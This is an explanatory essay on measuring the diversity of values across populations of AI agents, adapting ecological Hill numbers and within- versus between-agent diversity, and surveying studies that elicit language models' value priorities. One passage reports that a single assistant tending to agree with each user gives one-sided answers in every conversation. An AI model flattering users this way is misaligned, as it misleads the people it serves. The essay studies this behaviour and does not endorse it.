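# Measuring the diversity of values across a population of AI agents

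## Plurality within each agent and plurality across agents

The diversity of values in a group of AI agents is the variety in what they prioritize when two good things conflict, such as telling a patient the truth and sparing the patient distress. A group can be plural in its values because each agent's priorities vary from one occasion to the next, or because each agent has consistent priorities that differ from those of other agents. Most measures that AI researchers use capture variety within one system. Ecologists have measures for both the variety of species within a place and the differences between places, but it is an open question how well those measures work for values.

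An *agent* is a deployed AI system, consisting of a language model and its instructions, memory and tools. The language model is called the *backbone model*, and many agents can share one. A *population* is the set of agents whose values a researcher measures together, with each agent given a weight, such as the fraction of users it serves. A *value position* is a category of answer that shows what an agent prioritizes. The *share* of a position is the fraction of all answers, weighted by agent, that fall in that category.

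Three hypothetical populations each contain four agents of equal weight. The agents face the same kind of dilemma many times, and each time an agent can favor honesty, autonomy (letting people decide for themselves), avoiding harm or fairness.

| Population | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | All answers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied agents | each position 25% | each position 25% | each position 25% | each position 25% | each position 25% |
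| Single-minded agents | honesty 100% | autonomy 100% | avoiding harm 100% | fairness 100% | each position 25% |
| Paired agents | honesty 50%, autonomy 50% | honesty 50%, autonomy 50% | avoiding harm 50%, fairness 50% | avoiding harm 50%, fairness 50% | each position 25% |

The last column is the same in every row, so a researcher who pooled the answers without recording which agent gave each one could not tell the populations apart.

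Someone who uses the agents could tell the populations apart. If one agent is given the same dilemma twice, its two answers match a quarter of the time among the varied agents, half the time among the paired agents and always among the single-minded agents. If two different agents are given the dilemma, their answers match a quarter of the time among the varied agents, one time in six among the paired agents and never among the single-minded agents. (The paired agents match one time in six because only one of the other three agents shares a given agent's positions, and those two match half the time.) Switching off one single-minded agent also removes a whole value position, whereas switching off a varied agent leaves the pooled shares unchanged. Ecologists' alpha and beta diversity quantify these differences by separating total diversity into within-agent and between-agent parts.

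Evaluators of AI values usually test one agent at a time and give it an *alignment score*, which measures how close its answers come to a chosen target. The score therefore depends on the choice of target. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that asking whether a system is aligned makes no sense until someone specifies for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Suppose the target is an even split over the four positions, and the score is the overlap between the agent's shares and the target's. Every varied agent then scores 1, every paired agent 0.5 and every single-minded agent 0.25, even though the pooled answers of each population match the target exactly.

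### Pluralism as a property of one model

The usual vocabulary for pluralism in AI also focuses on single systems. It comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defines three ways in which "a single model or system" can be pluralistic. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerable* model answers faithfully from whatever perspective it is told to take. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a given reference group of people does.

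Among the invented agents, a varied agent does well under both the Overton and the distributional definitions, because over a run of answers it covers all four positions and matches any public that divides evenly among them. A single-minded agent fails under both, even though the other three agents in its population cover the positions it leaves out. The shares of answers don't show whether a model is steerable. One perfectly steerable backbone model could run all four single-minded agents, with a different instruction for each, and the model would then count as fully pluralistic even though none of the agents built on it would.

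The three definitions are still standard. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works available by October 2026 and kept all three. They added the question of whether a model should match the preferences of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. Their survey is about matching a model to groups of people, but one of their hypothetical examples also applies to agents. Two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities reproduces the overall 50–50 split but is off by 0.6 for each group, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each group is replaced by an agent, the pooled answers can likewise match the target exactly while every agent has a large error.

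Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a single assistant that tends to agree with each user can give a one-sided answer in every conversation, while its answers across all users look plural. A researcher who finds that an agent's answers vary therefore has to check whether they vary for the same user and question, or only because the users differ.

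For a worked example of a per-model score, take the OvertonScore of Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and took 60 contested questions from two existing collections. Each participant took three of the questions, wrote a short answer, voted on other people's answers and rated how well the responses of eight language models represented the participant's own view. The votes sorted participants into opinion groups, and each group stood for one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give its response an average of at least 4 out of 5. Then, for model *M* and question *x*,

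coverage(*M*, *x*) = viewpoints that *M*'s response covers ÷ all viewpoints on *x*,

and the OvertonScore is the average coverage over the 60 questions. On gun control the participants fell into six viewpoints. A response that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33, even if those two happened to include about two thirds of the participants. (A weighted variant, which counts people instead of viewpoints, would give 0.66.) The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of a possible 1.

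The same study also scores the eight models as a group. If a viewpoint counts as covered when at least one model covers it, the score rises to 0.687. So the models leave out partly different viewpoints, which eight separate scores would not reveal. I would not attribute the whole rise to complementarity, though, because pooling can never lower coverage, and noisy ratings give each viewpoint eight chances to be rated as covered.

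Real models can come close to the single-minded agents. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically defensible recommendations that trade off autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice. Each of 12 language models answered every dilemma ten times, and each of 25 physicians answered once. The models' written answers discussed most of the values on both sides, with an average coverage of 0.86 out of 1. Yet each model tended to make the same decision when asked again. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The physicians were split, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same recommendation.

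The models varied considerably from one another. Chandak and colleagues used the decisions to estimate how much weight each model and each physician gave to the four values, then measured the distance between these profiles, where 0 means identical. Two models differed by 0.100 on average and two physicians by 0.114. The difference between these averages is well within the margin of error, but with only 12 models that margin is wide enough that a real difference could go undetected. The term "single-minded" also needs qualification, because a model that always decides a given case the same way may favour autonomy in that case and justice in the next. For two of the 12 models, a statistical test could not distinguish the overall profile from equal weight on all four values.

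### Whether agents ought to differ

Some researchers want diversity to come from differences between AI systems. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) contrast their approach with the usual attempt to make one AI represent diverse views better. They favour "a decentralized ecosystem or market" with many sources of authority over AI. They argue that any single system's failings matter much less in a healthy ecosystem, because people can choose an AI that suits their identity or task.

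Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time and information would settle on a single ethics. If disagreement persists even under good conditions, giving every AI system the same values means some communities live under the values of others. They prefer to let communities customise their systems, under several overlapping authorities.

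The argument depends heavily on people being able to choose which agents they consult. A person who meets one randomly assigned agent, once, has a one in four chance of encountering each value position in all three invented populations. The population of single-minded agents serves people better only if they can find the agent that shares their priorities, or consult several and compare. Chandak and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a patient gets whichever model the clinic has installed and doesn't benefit from the variety among the others.

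Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* makes a different case for plurality, in the context of how many people should hold power after a very rapid advance in AI. It concerns human powerholders rather than AI agents, but the mechanisms are general. First, a larger group is more likely to include a rare kind of person. If one person in 10,000 is strongly committed to the right values, a ruling group of 100 has about a 1% chance of including such a person. Second, members of a larger group can gain more from trade. If everyone values some common good at a small fraction *m* of what they value most for themselves, contributing to it jointly becomes worthwhile once the group has at least 1/*m* members. Third, disagreement among equals may improve how each of them reflects. Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to 1 million, but warns that the figure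 is very sensitive to guesses about how common the various types of people are.

Forethought's estimate assumes that the powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen humans do. AI agents may differ much less. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that nominally independent agents may share models, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. That warning is about knowledge, but a shared backbone model could also narrow the agents' values, and a thousand agents might then have little more moral variety than ten.

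Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) also focus on knowledge in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They argue that diverse teams of AI agents search more widely for solutions and are slower to settle on a wrong one, and they criticize standard benchmarks for measuring single models. Their argument does not directly apply to values, since agents with very different methods of inquiry can have identical priorities.

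*On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) concludes that many types of diversity have some intrinsic value, though perhaps a weak one compared with other values. It also argues that diversity is a property of groups, which matters for measurement. It makes sense to ask how diverse a frog and a human are together, but not how diverse either one is alone.

The case against diversity across agents is strongest where a single deviant agent can do great damage. When Forethought adds "destroyers" to its model, people who would wreck everything if they could, each new powerholder brings a further risk, and beyond about 10,000 powerholders the extra diversity does more harm than good. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one actor could have such power. Whether a single AI agent could have it presumably depends on what access the agent has.

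Advocates of plurality still want every agent to hold some values. Leibo and colleagues argue that coexistence often relies on widely held rules of procedure and on shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, so persistent disagreement does not mean "anything goes". Sorensen and colleagues allow safety restrictions on which answers count as reasonable, and they note that random variation is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Uniformity can also help on ordinary tasks, and *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), a study of groups of language models, acknowledges that homogeneous teams may outperform diverse ones.

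These positions are compatible in many cases. An operator could require every agent to refuse to help with a massacre and still want the agents to differ on how to weigh a patient's wishes against the patient's safety. A diversity measure cannot determine which values all agents must share and which may vary, because an agent with harmful values raises the score as readily as any other new agent.

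### Why ecology

Ecologists have long had to distinguish diversity within a site from diversity across sites. A forest with twenty species of tree may have all twenty in every plot or a different handful in each, and a species list for the whole forest would be the same in both cases. Ecologists also went through a period of confusion about how to measure diversity, which AI researchers may want to avoid. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) recounts how ecologists proposed dozens of competing measures, until one critic dismissed species diversity as a "nonconcept", and how they then increasingly agreed on Hill numbers, a family of measures that express diversity as a number of equally common species.

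Researchers have already applied some of this to language models, though not to measure values. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) applies one of the Hill numbers to groups of models that train on their own output. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics and measured the variety within each model and in the pooled responses. Metaphors about time were the least varied within models but the third least varied in the pool.

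## Turning agents' values into countable data

Ecologists begin with a table that has a row for each site, a column for each species and a count in each cell. For AI agents, each row is an agent, each column is a value position, and each cell holds a share:

share of position *j* for agent *i* = agent *i*'s answers on position *j* ÷ all of agent *i*'s coded answers.

Every row therefore adds up to 1. Here is the table for three invented agents that each gave 20 answers to medical dilemmas.

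| Agent | Honesty | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Agent A favoured honesty in 12 of its 20 answers, so its entry in the table is 0.60. To fill in such a table, a researcher has to choose the questions, draw several answers from each agent, code the answers (sort them into positions) and decide how much each agent counts. Any of these choices can change the diversity score.

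### From questions to shares

A position can appear in the table only if some question lets agents take it. If no dilemma sets honesty against fairness, the table will not show which of the two an agent puts first. A researcher who combines several sets of questions also has to decide how much weight to give each one. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) took 5,144 situations from four sets, ranging in size from 104 to 3,000, and gave each set a quarter of the weight so that the largest would not dominate.

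It helps to make a separate table for each question before averaging. Suppose one agent always favours honesty in the first dilemma and fairness in the second, while another picks one of these values at random each time. Both agents average 0.5 for honesty and 0.5 for fairness across the two dilemmas, although only the second agent is unpredictable.

A single answer can't show whether an agent's answers vary, so each agent has to answer each question several times. Each answer should come from a fresh conversation, because an agent that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. If the question offers fixed options, their order has to vary too. Chetvergov and colleagues tested 35 configurations, each a language model with fixed settings, and found that order affected the answers of all 18 that gave enough usable data to check. The effect ranged from an 11-point lean away from the option labelled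 A to a 16-point lean towards it.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) warn in *GYROval* against treating repeated answers to one question as independent evidence, a mistake known as pseudoreplication. A hundred answers to one dilemma give a precise estimate for that dilemma but almost no information about other dilemmas.

Coding requires more judgment than any other step. The simplest rule assigns each answer to one position, but a coder can also split an answer across several. If a coder scores an argument 0.8 for security, 0.4 for benevolence and 0.4 for universal welfare, dividing by the total of 1.6 gives shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This fractional coding loses some information, because an agent that weighs security and fairness equally in every answer gets the same row as an agent that argues for security half the time and fairness the other half.

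Language models now do much of the labelling of values in agents' answers, and the results depend on which model is used. When Chetvergov and colleagues ran five automatic scorers on the same free-text answers, one found more than one value in 1% of the answers and another in 96%. Relying on the second scorer instead of the first would probably make each agent's values look far more plural. Human labels are an imperfect standard too, since three people who labelled 200 of the answers agreed only moderately (0.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

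Coding errors matter most when they fall unevenly. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) used language models to code Germans' stated reasons for taking part in surveys, rather than their values. The models coded some categories better than others, so without extra training on the task, their category shares differed from those of human coders. A researcher could have humans code a sample of every agent's outputs and check the model's accuracy on each position separately, because high overall accuracy can hide a position that the model nearly always misses.

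### Four ways to elicit values

A fixed survey gives every agent the same questions and options, so agents are easy to compare with one another and with people. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small, now old language models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and priorities. The results depended heavily on how the models produced their answers. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and sampled its words at random, its mean squared difference from the average American answers was 0.022, with answers rescaled from 0 to 1. When it always took the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188. Germany and Iran, the furthest apart of the six countries in the study, differ by 0.069, so depending on one technical setting, the model looked either fairly close to Americans or further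 from them than any of these countries is from another.

Libovický recommends dozens of samples and treats each conversation as one respondent, so researchers can check whether answers correlate as they do in people, for example whether concern for social justice comes with concern for the environment. The Mistral model's answers did not correlate this way, even in the setting where its averages best matched people's. Survey items are also mostly general statements, and an agent can agree that honesty matters without putting it first when the truth would hurt someone.

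Open questions let agents raise considerations the researcher did not list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, took 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions and compared one human debate on each with debates written by five AI systems. A language model extracted the premises of each argument and scored them on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Li and colleagues turned the scores into shares, as in the fractional example above, and averaged them over each speech and each debate. The AI debates invoked at least as many of the ten values as the human ones, but individual AI speeches spread their appeals more thinly. This method records which values a speaker mentions, and a debater assigned to one side may mention security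 ten times without caring much about it. Li and colleagues say they measure appeals in the text, not a model's commitments.

Forced choices show an agent's priorities more directly, because the agent has to choose one value over others. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built 15,000 multiple-choice questions from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different Schwartz value. The share of choices expressing each value was nearly the same across all ten language models tested, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models. Among 47 people, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

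That contrast probably overstates how much more people differ than models do. Each person answered about 107 questions, whereas most of the models answered 75,000 (every question in five wordings), so the human profiles contain far more noise. Two models can also have the same overall shares and still choose differently in particular dilemmas. Even so, correlations this high mean that the models' overall priorities differ little. The models' self-reported values on a standard questionnaire correlated only weakly with their choices, at 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people.

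A forced choice hides indecision. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between values in the abstract and then between actions in concrete dilemmas. When the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" or "depends", the models gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Leaving out these undecided answers made the remaining stated preferences better predictors of forced choices in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas allowed the same two answers, many models rarely chose a side, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

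A table of agents' answers needs a rule for undecided ones. Suppose an agent says "depends" 90 times out of 100, favours honesty 8 times and autonomy twice. If the table leaves out the undecided answers, the agent's shares are 0.8 for honesty and 0.2 for autonomy, and it looks strongly committed to honesty. With a column for "depends", the shares are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. If the agents must act in deployment, the shares without undecided answers may be the relevant ones, but the researcher should also report how many answers were left out.

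A researcher can also set two values against each other without offering fixed options. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to find gaps in the documents that developers write to govern their models' behaviour. They started from 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write more than 410,000 user requests that force a trade-off. Twelve models responded, and a language model scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) for each value in the pair. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more. If six models score 2 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests divided most of the models substantially.

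These requests were written to provoke differences, so they are useful for finding them but poor for estimating how common they are. Each model also has only one score per value on each request, so we cannot tell from the standard deviation whether the models hold different views or each would answer differently on another try. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also had a model name the values that each response expressed *distinctively* compared with the others, then sorted these into 26 categories. This is a sensible way to describe a model's character, but a diversity measure built on those categories would be biased upwards because the instruction leaves out whatever the models share.

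Researchers can also study the values that AI expresses in real conversations, without inventing questions. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic took 700,000 conversations that people had with the company's Claude models during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the response called for judgment and not just facts. A Claude model then listed the values that the AI expressed in each conversation, and human reviewers judged that the listed values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. The model identified 3,307 distinct values. The most common, helpfulness, appeared in 23.4% of conversations.

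Because a conversation can express several values, we divide that percentage by the average number of values per conversation to get a share in the table's sense. The AI expressed 4.0 values per conversation on average, so helpfulness accounts for roughly 23.4 ÷ 4.0, or 6%, of all value mentions. The five most common values together account for about 24%.

In this method, users choose the questions. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" mostly when people asked for relationship advice, and in about 20% of the conversations where it supported a user's values, it expressed the same value as the user. Two identical agents could therefore get different rows if one served novelists and the other served accountants. To compare agents fairly, a researcher would have to match their conversations by task and type of user. The privacy rules also removed features found in only one or a few conversations.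 Ecologists use counts of rare species to estimate how many species they have missed, and a similar estimate for values would need the rare features that were removed.

### Whether the methods agree

The four methods may give different rows for the same agent. Chetvergov and colleagues presented the same situations as options to rate one at a time, as forced choices and as open questions, then ranked the ten Schwartz values for each model under each method. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Between a standard values questionnaire and free answers, it was 0.04. These figures are exploratory, because they cover only 14 to 17 configurations and too few of the free answers could be scored reliably. Still, the correlations are low enough that filling some rows from a survey and others from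 conversations is risky, since differences between methods would look like differences between agents.

Some of the gap between methods may be common to all agents. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten recent models prioritized values on a questionnaire and in concrete conflicts. Tradition and benevolence gained priority in the conflicts for all ten models, and conformity lost priority for nine. If every agent shifted by the same amount, the differences between agents would stay the same.

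Didenko and colleagues offer some support for that hope. They gave 20 models scenarios in which both options are legitimate, and varied the role, topic, language and amount of randomness. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models mostly kept their rank order. However, diversity also depends on the distances between scores. Agents scoring 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 rank in the same order as agents scoring 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, but the first group is far more diverse.

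There are no known correct answers that would show which method is right. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) draws on the branch of economics that uses surveys to estimate what people would pay for things such as cleaner air. Economists can sometimes compare the answers with real payments, but this check isn't available for a language model, which has nothing of its own at stake. Researchers can still test predictions about how answers should change. For instance, people should value a large nature reserve at least as much as a small part of it. A similar test for honesty would give an agent cases in which telling a patient the truth does more and more harm. If the agent chose honesty more often as the harm grew, its answers would probably not reflect how it weighs honesty against harm.

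For agents that act, the best default seems to be to record their choices in realistic conflicts between values and check the results with a second method. The priorities that agents state can be badly misleading. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), two models each ranked privacy 14th when asked about their values, but it came first in their choices.

### Categories or traits

The columns can be categories, as in the table above, or *traits*, which are scores on a set of axes. Schwartz's ten values can serve as either. A researcher can record which of the ten an answer favours, or score each agent from 1 to 6 on all ten. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) does both, turning questionnaires into trait profiles and open answers into category shares.

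| | Categories | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Each cell holds | the share of an agent's answers on one position | an agent's score on one axis |
| Each row | adds up to 1 | has no fixed total |
| Measures it permits | Hill numbers, within-agent and between-agent diversity, estimates of positions not yet seen | distances between agents, functional diversity (how agents spread out in the space of traits) |

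Some measures work with both positions and trait scores. Rao's quadratic entropy is the average dissimilarity between two random draws. The draws can be answers, if the researcher specifies how similar the positions are, or agents, if their trait scores give a distance. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the trait approach, treating each agent's survey answers as a list of numbers and measuring the distances between lists.

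Dividing each trait score by the agent's total converts the scores into shares, but it gives identical rows to an agent that scores 6 on everything and an agent that scores 2 on everything. Researchers often subtract each agent's average score to remove such differences in style, but this produces negative numbers, which cannot be shares. Labelling each agent by its highest score is also unreliable when the top scores are close. In one of the scorers that Chetvergov and colleagues tested, the median gap between the top two values was 0.00024, so the label would be close to arbitrary.

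Sorting values into categories requires someone to draw the boundaries, and that choice can change which population looks more diverse. Suppose the answers in population X are split equally among four positions: volunteering bad news, telling the truth when asked, correcting a false belief and avoiding harm. Those in population Y are split equally among three: telling the truth when asked, autonomy and fairness. X has more positions than Y, but if the researcher merges the three kinds of truth-telling into "honesty", X has only two and Y still has three. Merging can also hide differences between agents. If each position in X belonged to a different agent, three of the four agents would look identical after the merge.

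The number of values found in real data depends heavily on how researchers group them. Huang, Durmus and colleagues grouped their 3,307 values into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5, so the same conversations could yield any of these counts. Researchers also group the values in well-established lists differently. Schwartz's ten values form four broader groups, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues put hedonism under openness to change, with stimulation. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, put it under self-enhancement, with power and achievement. An agent that divides its answers between hedonism and stimulation falls into one group under the first scheme and two under the second. Researchers can reduce the effect of these choices by fixing the list before seeing the results and reporting the score at two or more levels of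 detail.

### What the weights mean

Pooling the rows requires a weight for each agent, and the weights must add up to 1:

pooled share of position *j* = sum over all agents of (agent's weight × agent's share of position *j*).

Suppose the three agents in the first table work in the same health system. Agent A is a chat assistant with 80% of the users. Agent B sorts referrals and makes 70% of the decisions. Agent C monitors wards and accounts for 80 of the 100 running copies.

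| Weighting | Weights of A, B, C | Honesty | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one vote | one third each | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Running copies | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Users | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Decisions | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The leading position can be honesty, fairness or avoiding harm, depending on the weights. Each result is correct for a different question. Counting each agent once shows how varied the available systems are. Weighting by users shows which values a randomly chosen user would encounter, and weighting by decisions shows which values influenced a randomly chosen outcome. Weighting by copies matters when the copies act on their own or vote as a group.

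When data from real use are counted by conversation, heavily used models and frequent users get more weight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 91% of the conversations that Huang, Durmus and colleagues sampled, so their overall profile is mostly that of one model.

Giving each model one vote can produce a very different result from weighting models by how many decisions they make. In *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026), five models judged the same 600 credit applicants. The share of applicants that a model rated as good risks ranged from 5.5% to 68%, although the models were about equally accurate. With one vote per model, the average is 34%. If the strictest model handled 90% of applications and the other four shared the rest equally, the average would fall to 9%. The study measured lending decisions rather than value positions, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

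Identical copies of an agent belong in one row of the data, because they are one agent answering more than once. If each copy had its own row and equal weight, a developer could change the diversity score just by starting more copies. With 97 copies of agent A and one each of three other agents, A would have 97% of the weight. Copies that keep separate memories are harder to classify, since they may begin as one agent and later diverge.

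Different instructions make different agents even on a shared backbone model. Huang, Zhao and colleagues built communities of up to 30 agents on a single Llama model, each with its own persona. These agents deserve 30 rows if the question is how varied that community is. Because they share a model, they are not 30 independent pieces of evidence about AI systems in general. Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which Didenko and colleagues cite:

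design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of agents in a cluster and *ρ* is how strongly their answers correlate. With 30 agents and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, and the 30 agents carry about as much information as two independent ones.

Separate backbone models do not guarantee independence either. The ten models that Huang, Qin and colleagues tested came from ten companies in two countries, but their overall choices were almost indistinguishable. Recording the backbone model next to each row is useful because a researcher can then recompute the score with one vote per backbone and see how much of the diversity comes from the instructions.

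## Hill numbers: counting the value positions in a population

Pooling a population's answers gives the share that favours each value position. Suppose that in one population 70% of the answers favour honesty and 10% each favour autonomy, fairness and avoiding harm. In a second population, half the answers favour honesty and half favour autonomy. The first population has more positions, but the second is more evenly split, so it isn't obvious which is more diverse.

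*Hill numbers*, which the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973, express diversity as an *effective number* of positions, which is the number of equally common positions that would be just as diverse. Roswell, Harrison and Genung (2022) call them the consensus best measures of biodiversity. The blog post *Measuring diversity* (2011) points out that the mathematics isn't specific to biology. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applied Hill numbers to the factual claims that language models make, and *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applied them to the geography of AI-generated images, but neither study measured values.

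### An average of rarities

For positions with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the Hill number of order q is

D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q)),

where the sum includes only positions with a share above zero. The researcher chooses the order q, which can be anything from 0 upwards. A higher order gives rare positions less influence. Squaring, for instance, turns a share of 0.7 into 0.49 but a share of 0.1 into only 0.01. The outer exponent converts the sum back into a number of positions. With four equal shares and q = 2, the sum is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and raising 0.25 to the power −1 gives 4.

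*Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) explains the formula more intuitively in terms of a position's rarity, which is one divided by its share. In the first population, honesty has a rarity of 1.43, and each of the other three positions has a rarity of 10. A Hill number is the average rarity of an answer, and the order determines which kind of average to take.

| Order q | Kind of average | Shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Shares 0.5, 0.5 |
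|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ordinary (arithmetic) mean | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | geometric mean | 2.56 | 2 |
| 2 | harmonic mean | 1.92 | 2 |
| infinity | smallest rarity | 1.43 | 2 |

The ordinary mean is 0.7 × 1.43 + 0.3 × 10 = 4. The geometric mean multiplies instead of adding, which gives 1.43^0.7 × 10^0.3 = 2.56. The harmonic mean is one over the average share, or 1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 1.92. In the second population, both positions have a rarity of 2, so every kind of average gives 2.

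The formula also works for orders below 0, but the results no longer make sense as measures of diversity. At q = −1, the first population would score 5.6, whereas four equally common positions would score only 4. Leinster sets negative orders aside for this reason.

### What each order measures

At order 0, the Hill number is the count of positions, because any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1. Ecologists call this *richness*. It can be a poor guide to what a population is like. For example, Leinster notes that there are eight living species of great ape, but 99.99% of individual apes are human. The richness is 8, but the effective number is barely above 1 at nearly every other order. For AI agents, a position that appears in one answer out of 10,000 counts as much as the most common one, so a single coding mistake can raise the score by 1.

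The formula divides by zero at order 1, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of the *Shannon entropy*. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about the next answer. It is calculated from the surprise of each possible outcome, which is the logarithm of one over its probability. Newman and Peres-Neto (2025), in *From metrics to meaning*, illustrate surprise with coins. If the coin is fair, heads and tails each carry 1 bit of surprise. If it lands heads seven times out of eight, tails carries 3 bits and heads only 0.19.

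Entropy is the average surprise, which is 1 bit for the fair coin and 0.54 bits for the biased one. In the first population of agents, an answer favouring honesty has a surprise of 0.515 bits and any other answer has 3.322 bits, so the entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 3.322 = 1.357 bits.

Jost (2006) describes entropy in bits as the smallest average number of yes/no questions needed to identify a randomly drawn species. Two equally likely possibilities take one question, four take two and eight take three. We convert questions back to possibilities by raising 2 to the power of the entropy, so an entropy of 1.357 bits corresponds to 2^1.357 = 2.56 equally likely possibilities. With natural logarithms, we raise *e* instead of 2 and get the same result.

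The Hill number of order 2 is one over the chance that two answers drawn at random favour the same position. In the first population, this chance is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, so the Hill number is 1.92. It is also the average number of pairs we would have to draw to find a matching one. Ecologists call it the *inverse Simpson* index, and political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

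As q goes to infinity, the Hill number approaches one over the share of the most common position. This limit is useful for checking whether one position dominates, but it ignores how the remaining answers are spread.

Scores at different orders can differ greatly on real data. Anthropic researchers identified 3,307 distinct values in Claude's conversations, so the score at order 0 is 3,307. Helpfulness, the most common value, accounted for about 6% of value mentions, which puts the score at order infinity at about 17. The five most common values accounted for about 24% of mentions, and the squares of their shares alone add up to more than 0.011, so the score at order 2 can't be much above 90. These figures describe values mentioned mostly by one model, not the positions of a population. Still, "thousands of values" and "a few dozen values" could both be fair summaries of the data.

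### Reporting the whole profile

Which of the two invented populations is more diverse depends on the order. The population with four positions scores 2.56 at order 1 and 1.92 at order 2, while the other scores 2 at both. Their scores are equal at an order of about 1.8. A researcher who reported only one order could therefore call either population more diverse without making an arithmetic error.

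A *diversity profile* is a graph of the Hill number against the order q. It never rises as q increases, and it is flat if all the positions present are equally common. A steep drop on the left means that many positions are rare. When one profile lies above another at every order, the choice of order doesn't affect which population ranks as more diverse. The study of AI-generated images gives the example of two forests, one with a Hill number of 10 at every order and the other with a Hill number that starts at 2 and falls.

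Profiles often cross in practice. Leinster examined published data on marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf and found that the profiles crossed for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. Nobody seems to have counted crossings for the values of AI agents, but they seem likely wherever one population has a dominant position and several rare ones while another is split evenly between a few.

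Leinster recommends using all the orders together, partly because scientists may otherwise pick the measure that suits their conclusion, even without meaning to. For a population of agents, a table with orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity would usually show that a crossing exists, and the graph would show where it occurs. The left end of the graph needs the most caution because it depends on rare positions, which a small sample can easily miss.

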